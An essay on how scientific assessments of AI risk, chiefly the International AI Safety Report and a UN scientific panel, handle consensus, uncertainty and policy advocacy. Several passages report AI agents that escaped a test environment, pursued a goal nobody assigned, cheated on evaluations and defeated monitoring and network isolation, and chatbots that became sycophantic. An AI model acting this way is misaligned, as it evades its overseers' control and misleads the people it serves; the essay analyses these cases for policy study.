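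The members also explain part of the disagreement. They cite a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, in which most of the variation was among experts considering the same scenario for AI progress. These experts disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how far AI would advance. A finance ministry therefore has reason to study its labour market as well as the latest models.

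The members report the survey's headline figure less carefully. The main text gives a median of about 1.2% a year by 2030 for AI's contribution to American productivity growth. A footnote gives the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, which would include growth unrelated to AI. The footnote also attributes the median to economists, whereas the main text seems to attribute it to everyone surveyed.

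Readers can follow the citations to the economists who disagree, but they cannot find out whether the Panel's members do. The members' disclaimer that the report is a "broad consensus", which no member has to endorse in full, does not help. If the report contained 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejected five, there would be 200 objections. Every finding would have 38 supporters if the objections were spread evenly, but if they all fell on the same ten findings, each of those would have only 20. The disclaimer would fit both cases, but in the second, a government should trust the ten disputed findings much less than the rest.

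The members list seven areas, from labour markets to the effectiveness of governance, where they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list is useful, but unlike the IPCC's two ratings, it does not consistently separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence. That distinction helps researchers decide whether to run new studies or work out why the existing ones differ.

The evidence on jobs conflicts. The members cite a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect. In one section they treat this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the studies may also have covered different workers or periods, which the members do not discuss. Readers who saw only that section would be too confident, because the members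 write in their list of gaps that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

### How emphasis can mislead

An assessment can mislead even if every sentence is accurate, because its authors choose what to put first and how much space to give each subject. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that authors can also word findings to avoid either false alarms or missing real effects. After the companies' inconclusive 2025 tests on biological weapons, for example, authors worried about false alarms would stress that the danger was unproven, while those worried about missing a real danger would stress that it had not been ruled out.

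Some critics think that attention to catastrophic risks comes at the expense of harms that are already happening. The 2026 Safety Report partly supports this view. Going by its contents page, loss of control has the longest of the eight sections on particular risks, at about eight of 51 pages. Yet Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks. Biological and chemical risks take another seven pages, and the other 36 cover fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy, several of which have documented victims. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report's scope, so readers know to look elsewhere for other harms.

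The charge fits the United Nations report less well. Its executive summary covers sexual abuse images, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots before it turns to possible catastrophes. Two of the report's seven domain sections cover human rights, information, culture and child safety. The report also includes examples that would rarely come up in a debate about superintelligence, such as a machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

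Defenders of the emphasis on catastrophe can reply that the space an assessment gives a risk should reflect how bad the outcome would be as well as how often it has happened. This is a good reason to cover loss of control at length before it has harmed anyone. But the argument depends on an estimate of how probable the outcome is, which is what experts disagree about most.

### Salvaggio on human responsibility

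Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, objected in July 2026 to how the UN Panel's members describe AI. He notes that the OECD defined AI systems in 2019 as working towards "human-defined objectives" but dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 at least described a system as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The Panel's members define AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers.

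He calls the result "the system from nowhere". The members write, for example, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering and agreeing with users. In his account, companies strengthened this habit by training the models on human feedback, and executives then released them because their business depends on keeping users engaged. A government that reads the members' version may look for ways to control a machine instead of looking at the decisions companies made. He thinks Bengio's warnings about existential risk make the problem worse, because they focus attention on the system's power and give the industry free advertising.

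Salvaggio is right about the definition and about sentences like the one on sycophancy. He exaggerates when he writes that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The members write that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. The first section of their chapter on evidence lists six problems with testing, including models that have memorised the answers, although he accuses the chapter of relying on benchmarks without acknowledging their limits. His complaint about the workers who label training data is stronger, since the members mention that work only in passing.

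One reply to him is that developers do not choose everything their models do. A company can reward answers that users like without wanting its chatbot to encourage a delusion. The company is still responsible for the product, but a regulator also needs to know how the behaviour arose, because that affects whether the company can fix it. The IPCC, which he recommends as a model, attributes global warming to human activity and also explains how the climate responds. The Panel could likewise write that companies trained chatbots on feedback that favoured agreement, which made the chatbots sycophantic. This would be no more prescriptive than the Panel's present wording, and governments would learn more from it.

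### Does consensus understate fast-moving risks?

Other critics worry that the need for consensus may lead authors to exclude or play down extreme possibilities, because agreement is easiest to reach on expected outcomes with numerical estimates. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism of the IPCC and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Both AI reports include extreme possibilities. The Safety Report's range includes dramatic acceleration, and the UN Panel's members write that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But "may" could mean a probability of 1% or 50%, so governments learn that the members take catastrophe seriously but not how probable they think it is.

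The critics have better evidence on the speed of AI progress. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which experts gave AI models even odds of scoring 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. Five months later, the UN Panel's members reported a top FrontierMath score of 88%. The two figures may not cover the same problems, but the forecast looks several years too slow. An assessment that relied on it would have understated the pace of progress even without political pressure.

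Experts can also overestimate AI's practical effects when they judge by test scores. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed it was making them more productive. Models have improved since, but the study is a reason not to treat high scores as proof of large effects on the economy. A general rule to lean towards alarm would correct underestimates but make overestimates worse. Authors would do better to report test results and practical effects separately, with a confidence rating for each.

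### Should a research conference build the consensus?

Bommasani thinks the field has many ways to produce evidence and a few to synthesise it, but none to form a consensus. In his view, the Safety Report's writers can identify an existing consensus but have too much other work to build one. He proposes that NeurIPS, an AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024, take on the task of building consensus. He wrote the proposal before the UN formed its Panel and does not compare his proposal with it.

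He suggests three trials. A standing working group would lead discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would publish surveys of scientists' views and analyses of conflicting evidence. The organisers would hold debates on contested questions and survey researchers before and after the conference.

He would apply this to fairly narrow questions. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to run evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but experts have not agreed which evaluations those are. They also disagree about rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations specified in a Biden administration executive order. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with more direct measures.

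Bommasani expects other researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business and that they disagree too much to reach a consensus. He replies that peer review already helps form consensus, and that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them together. People who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree on better ways to measure them. These replies work better for a question such as whether an evaluation is reliable than for how much risk a society should accept, which more evidence would not settle.

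NeurIPS might not be freer of outside interests than an appointed panel. No government chooses who attends, although a host country can refuse visas. Bommasani notes, however, that industry has a large presence among attendees and a place in the conference's leadership, and that the conference depends extensively on its money. He believes the organisers could manage this much as they manage conflicts of interest when researchers review papers. But an organiser can usually find a reviewer with no connection to a paper's authors, whereas a legal threshold for AI models affects every large developer, and so everyone those developers employ or fund.

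The mix of attendees could also decide the result of a survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of company employees and 60% of other researchers favour a certain threshold. If company employees made up 40% of respondents, 48% of the total would favour it. If they made up 17.5%, the share of UN Panel members with leading company posts, about 55% would. A company could therefore shift the result by sending more staff, even if nobody changed their mind.

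A professional community would probably face less pressure from governments than the UN Panel does, but more from companies. The UN can also balance its Panel by region and discipline, whereas a conference has to work with whoever attends. Bommasani sensibly suggests that researchers work through their technical disagreements and the Safety Report's writers report the outcome. If the organisers published survey answers by employer and source of funding, the writers could tell governments how many experts hold each view and whether those views vary with who employs or funds them.

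## How far scientists should go in advising on policy

The UN Panel's reports must be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. Its members may explain to governments how AI agents broke out of a test and describe ways to prevent a repeat, but they may not tell governments which one to choose. The IPCC has long followed the same rule.

IPCC authors avoid prescribing policy largely by writing conditional statements. In 2018 they reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero around 2050. Governments had already agreed in Paris to pursue that limit, so the authors could work out what it implied without choosing it themselves. Governments have set no comparable target for AI. A scientist who calls an AI safeguard inadequate therefore has to use her own standard of adequacy, and readers may mistake that standard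 for a scientific finding.

### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can take towards policy.

| Role | What the scientist does | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings without regard to their use | The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reported gains in machine translation and gave governments no advice |
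| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions that decision-makers ask | Britain's AI Security Institute tests how far a model could help someone misuse it |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one course of action | Around 400 scientists called in October 2026 for an international body to oversee containment standards |
| Honest broker | Sets out a range of options and what each would do | The UN Panel reviews how other industries manage dangerous systems |

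Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist presses for a policy while claiming only to report the science. A scientist who dislikes open-weight models, for instance, might say that "the science" requires governments to restrict them. Research could show how much harm these models add, but not whether preventing it is worth the loss to researchers and small companies.

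The right role also depends on the dispute. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so a forecaster only has to say where it is heading. In a dispute about abortion, people disagree about values, and further facts will not settle it. Pielke recommends the first two roles only where people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low. Policy on frontier AI meets neither condition, so under his scheme scientists who engage with it must choose between advocacy and honest brokering.

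He thinks a group can do the brokering more easily than a single expert, because its members will think of options that any one of them would miss. But someone has to decide which options to list. A panel might leave one out because it would not work or because the members find it unfair. Both reasons can be respectable, but only the first is scientific, and readers of the list cannot tell which one applied.

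### Why values may enter the science itself

Some philosophers think scientists cannot keep to the facts even when they try. Richard Rudner gave the classic version of their argument, now called the argument from inductive risk, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It runs as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject claims as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes an empirical claim certain, so anyone who accepts one risks being wrong.
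3. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.
6. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a claim that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Most people would want much better evidence for the claim about the drug.

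We can write the fourth step as arithmetic. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is dangerous with probability *p*. Wrongly calling it safe would do harm *D*, and wrongly calling it dangerous would cause a loss *L*. The expected harm from writing "safe" is *pD*, and the expected loss from writing "dangerous" is (1 − *p*)*L*. She should write "dangerous" when *pD* is larger, which happens when *p* is above *L*/(*D* + *L*). If she thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold is 10%. A colleague who thinks it is 19 times as bad has a threshold of 5%. If both put the probability at 8%, she will write "safe" and he will write "dangerous", even though they agree about the evidence.

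In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, and can report the 8% and let others decide what to do about it. He added that a scientist could not choose the right threshold anyway, because people use the same finding for different purposes. A hospital and a games company might both rely on the same finding about a model's reliability, but the consequences of a mistake would be very different for each.

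Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports 8% has accepted the claim that the probability is 8%, and she could be wrong about that too. This is true, but it only partly answers Jeffrey, because a government that receives the number can apply its own threshold, which it cannot do if it receives only the word "safe".

Heather Douglas found a more serious difficulty in the work scientists do before they can state any probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she discusses pathologists who re-examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about how many tumours they showed. Each had to classify the borderline slides, and counting more of them as tumours protects the public at industry's expense. AI testers make similar choices. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR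 published the result under each scoring rule, but no tester could do that for every small decision in a large evaluation.

In her later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but never to replace evidence. An assessor who fears a catastrophe may ask for stronger proof that a model is safe, but may not treat her fear as a reason to think it dangerous.

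Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) offers scientists another way to keep their values out of their advice. They can hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. If the tests are inconclusive, an assessor can write that they do not rule out danger, and she can be practically certain of that whatever her values are. Betz cites the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty as an example of this approach.

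Hedging makes a statement less informative, and the author still chooses what to emphasize. When the UN Panel published its July report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Betz could hardly fault the sentence, since nobody can give such a guarantee. But science cannot guarantee the safety of medicines either. By choosing a guarantee as the standard, Bengio put the burden of proof on those who think AI is safe. The burden may belong with them, but that does not follow from the evidence.

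Jeffrey's method works only if the probabilities are trustworthy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are not. Forecasters have no similar past events to count, no accepted theory to calculate from, and no track record on such questions. The UN Panel's members came close to agreeing when they wrote in their September brief that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood of human marginalisation or extinction is available.

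Jeffrey's reply works well for questions such as how often a model completes a particular cyberattack, because testers can run the attack many times. For the most serious risks, scientists must rely on Betz's hedged sentences. They cannot keep values out of these sentences entirely, but they can tell readers which kind of mistake they tried hardest to avoid.

### What leading researchers think their role is

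Few of the best-known AI researchers have chosen to be pure scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, treats public warning as part of a scientist's job. He wrote in May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. At the Nobel banquet in December 2024, he said that the world urgently needed research on how to stop AI systems from wanting to take control.

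Bengio has tried to warn the public about AI risks while holding official posts. He defends the UN Panel's rule against making recommendations but makes them in his own research. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle to argue for an alternative to the AI agents that companies are now building.

Yann LeCun thinks warnings about AI risk do harm. In October 2023 he wrote on X that Hinton, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research, which would leave a few companies in control of AI. He doesn't object to scientists taking part in politics, and days later he signed a statement organised by Mozilla that urged governments to favour openness. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing its models openly, so his advice also suited his employer.

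Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in the *Financial Times* in February 2025 that AI policy should be based on science and "not science fiction". Six months earlier she had publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. She then co-led the expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI. She has therefore been both an advocate and an official adviser on much the same subject while running her own AI company.

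Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments, but more cautiously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour policies that would be useful whichever view of AI's future turns out to be right, and they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. This is still advocacy, but it leaves more options open than most advocacy does.

In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after a dispute with Google over her research, replied with three co-authors that the concern should be what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, rather than "imaginary" digital minds. They called for regulation that protects people's rights and interests.

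Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that companies' liability for their own conduct already gives governments enough reason to act. They think scientists who base the case for action on catastrophic risk are relying on a contested claim they do not need.

These researchers all advise governments, and they disagree mainly about which harms have enough evidence behind them. When Li speaks of science fiction and Gebru of imaginary minds, each is judging that someone else's evidence is too weak, which is the third step of Rudner's argument. They seldom discuss how bad the mistake would be if they were wrong, although Rudner argues that this should affect the judgement.

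### How much evidence before governments act

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence can become a way to avoid acting. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used such demands to delay regulation. The available evidence is also uneven, because familiar harms are easier to measure than new ones and companies choose what to disclose.

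Casper and his co-authors separate rules that limit what developers may do from rules about process, such as duties to document, test and report. They think governments need much less evidence to justify process rules, which produce the evidence needed to decide on limits later. They propose 15 regulatory goals of this kind and conclude that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more to pursue them.

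Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Li and Narayanan, put more weight on evidence in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They want policy to draw on scientific understanding rather than hype, and to help produce evidence faster. Their proposals include encouraging tests before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers.

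The two sets of proposals overlap so much that a government could adopt most of both. The difference matters when a minister has to decide without the evidence she needs. Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and the tests are inconclusive. Casper and his co-authors give the minister reasons not to allow the release merely because the danger is unproven. Bommasani and his co-authors give her better ways to find out, but these may take longer than she has. In his separate paper on NeurIPS, Bommasani concedes that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly and that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists. He sees "aggressively pursuing evidence and consensus" as the better path, which is sensible advice for future decisions but doesn't help the minister much with this one.

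Process rules also involve value judgements. Whoever writes a duty to test for one danger has judged that this danger deserves the expense. The duty takes staff and money away from testing for other dangers, and a small developer may find it harder to pay for the tests than a large one.

Public health offers a way to make such judgements visible. Bommasani mentions GRADE, a system for scoring medical evidence. Panels that use it rate the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, and they can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients would otherwise die. An AI assessment could rate the evidence and leave governments to decide how strongly to recommend action, so that a minister could act on weak evidence without pretending it was strong.

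### Testing the rule on the September brief

On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face breach. The brief is the best available test of whether the Panel's members keep to their mandate. On the brief's web page, the Panel says it reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options "rather than issuing recommendations". The members also declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

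Common Dreams and Tucker and colleagues quote the brief at some length, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a press release with it. The main statements can be sorted as follows:

| Statement | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No human directed the agents' individual steps | Web page | Finding |
| The agents collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned | Brief | Finding, with some interpretation in the word "goal" |
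| Network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed | Brief | Finding |
| No reliable estimate of the likelihood of marginalisation or extinction is available | Brief | Finding about the evidence |
| Liability law is one established way to place some costs on those responsible | Brief | Option |
| Several layers of safeguards "need to be combined" | Brief | Mild call for action |
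| AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security | Press release | Judgement with consequences for policy |
| The traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" | Press release | Judgement |
| "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" | Qinghua Lu, a panel member, in the press release | Call for action |

The brief does fairly well on this test. The members presented the sentence about layers as a lesson of the incident, and they could have removed the prescription by writing that no single layer would have been enough. Lu made the clearest call for action, though she was vague about who "we" are. But she spoke as a panel member in the Panel's own press release, so readers had little reason to treat the call as her personal view.

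News reports made the calls stronger. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which carries the UN's own news story, opens by saying that the scientific body "called on Monday for AI safeguards to be adapted", presenting one member's opinion as a demand from all 40. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* went further and said that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". In the press release, the Panel had only suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security as well.

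Politicians made much plainer demands on the same day. dpa-AFX reports that 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, declared that AI must remain under human direction and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. Guterres welcomed their leadership and noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The rule intends this division of labour. However, Guterres also issued a statement strongly supporting the brief that day, so a hurried reader could easily attribute the politicians' demands to the scientists.

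Much the same happened in July, when the preliminary report came out and Guterres said that shared AI rules were essential (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*). He is free to draw such conclusions because he has no duty to avoid prescribing policy. But the Panel carries the UN's name, and his office recommended its members.

### Did the Panel appeal to the precautionary principle?

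The strongest reported breach of the rule is in *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Its headline says that countries need not wait until the risks are fully clear and should control AI agents early, and the article attributes this advice to the Panel. Such advice would be an appeal to the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

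The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a weaker claim in its press release. It says its members do not forecast severe loss of control, but also do not take the lack of certainty as a sign that humans will keep AI agents in check. This is a point of logic, since not knowing whether a bridge will hold is not evidence that it will. A government could accept the point and still wait, if it thought the downsides of acting early were too great. The headline follows from the Panel's statement only if a reader adds a view about how much risk is tolerable and what precautions are worth, and those are political questions.

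Under their mandate, the members could also describe the precautionary principle as a rule that governments have adopted elsewhere, much as they describe practices in aviation, but they could not tell governments to apply it to AI. A headline writer can easily miss this difference, and the Panel describes its brief as a set of options, so the word "should" in a news report is weak evidence that the members prescribed precaution. It is still understandable to suspect that they did, because Bengio had invoked the principle in his own research the year before.

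### Prescribing without saying "should"

Tucker and colleagues make a subtler charge. They think the members steered governments through their choice of case and vocabulary, which can happen without explicit recommendations. In their view, treating the breach as a problem of misaligned agents directed attention to technical fixes and away from the people who built and ran the system. In their account, the system did what it was built to do. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, but legitimate options were missing and the norms were weak, so harmful shortcuts became the logical way to reach it.

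Common Dreams quotes the members' reason for thinking otherwise. They write that an ordinary mistake becomes less likely as a system improves, but if the system is pursuing the wrong goal, better planning can make the unwanted behaviour worse. The distinction matters for policy because it affects whether more capable models will be safer. A company can still be responsible for training a system that pursues the wrong goal, just as it can for leaving a network open.

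The critics quote a passage from the brief that counts against their own charge. The members explain there that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", which does not shift blame to the model. But the critics are right that the members sometimes forget their own caution, as when they write that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. The logs can show that an agent gave up a reward and what it wrote at the time, but they are much poorer evidence that it did so willingly.

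It is fairer to criticize the treatment of liability. The members write that applying liability law to advanced AI raises difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. The last problem is real, because if a company worth $50 billion, to use invented numbers, caused $500 billion of damage, a court could recover at most a tenth of it, and the threat of being sued would be too weak to prevent the worst outcomes. But technical safeguards also have large problems, and the members acknowledge that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly. An honest broker would set out the likely effects, costs and failures of both options in the same form so that readers could compare them.

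### May a chair campaign in his own name?

Bengio's public appeals go well beyond anything in the brief. He signed the pause letter of March 2023 before he led either assessment. In October 2025, as Chair of the Safety Report, he signed a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. When he signed the letter of 13 October 2026, he was also co-chair of the UN Panel.

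The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban, and Bengio leads both of the bodies that governments would consult to find out whether that consensus existed. He would therefore be helping to judge whether the condition in his own appeal had been met. He might do so fairly, but a company that wanted to build superintelligence would have good reason to ask for a different judge.

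In September 2026 he also signed a paper with Hinton and scientists who work for AI companies. The company scientists' signatures make it harder to dismiss his concerns as hostility to the industry. But he has now co-authored work with employees of companies whose evidence both assessments have to judge, and a scientist can lose the appearance of independence by joining with companies as well as by campaigning against them.

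The IPCC has faced this problem before. In 2009 its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told the news agency AFP that as chair he could not take a position on a strict limit for carbon dioxide, but that he fully supported it as a human being. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC the following year, noted that IPCC leaders had been criticised for statements that seemed to advocate particular policies. It warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility, and asked for guidelines on who may speak for the organisation and how.

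Experimental results are less uniform. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain finding to support for a specific policy. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19*, told some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Donald Trump's supporters who were told this trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its advice on COVID-19.

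Endorsing a candidate is more partisan than signing a letter on AI safety, so the second result may overstate the danger to Bengio. But his most important readers are governments with established positions, and they are probably more like committed voters than like the general public. The United States has already declined to back the Safety Report, and it would not take much more for its officials to ignore it.

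The case for staying silent on policy is strongest for Bengio, who has the final say over the Safety Report's wording. Readers cannot see how he settled a dispute, so they have to rely on his reputation for openness to evidence. Each public appeal he makes also makes it more embarrassing for him to approve a finding that it was mistaken. The October letter had around 400 signatures besides his, so other scientists can campaign while he chairs the report.

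Supporters of open advocacy can answer that Bengio would hold the same opinions if he kept quiet, but readers would know less about them. A chair with strong views and no public record is more likely to be what Pielke calls a stealth advocate than one who signs letters. Supporters can also argue that someone who sincerely believes a technology could kill very large numbers of people has a moral duty to warn them, even while serving as chair. Company executives keep lobbying, so if the best-informed independent scientists stay silent, governments will get a larger share of their advice from people with a financial interest in the outcome.

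A third approach separates the roles of assessor and advocate, much as judges may hold opinions but do not comment on cases before them. A chair could campaign on questions the panel is not assessing, and keep quiet on the others from the start of drafting until some months after publication. But the UN Panel's remit covers nearly everything about civilian AI, so a strict version of this rule would keep its co-chairs quiet on almost the whole subject for their full three years.

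A narrower version seems the best option. It would cover only specific policies that bear on a report in progress or recently published, so a chair could still say in general terms that he considers AI dangerous. It should be stricter for the Safety Report, where one person decides, than for a panel of 40. The panel's members write their own procedures, so they could adopt it without asking governments. They could also keep calls for action out of official press releases, which would have been the easiest way to prevent the confusion over Lu's remark.

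The October letter shows how the narrower rule would work. In the brief, the members wrote that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, and Lu named incident reporting among the practices other sectors had learned to use. Twenty-two days later, Bengio signed a letter asking for an international body to oversee incident reporting. There is no sign that he shaped the brief to support the letter, and the finding about incidents is plausible regardless of who wrote it. Under the rule, he would not have signed, and a government that disliked the letter's demand would have had one less reason to doubt the finding.
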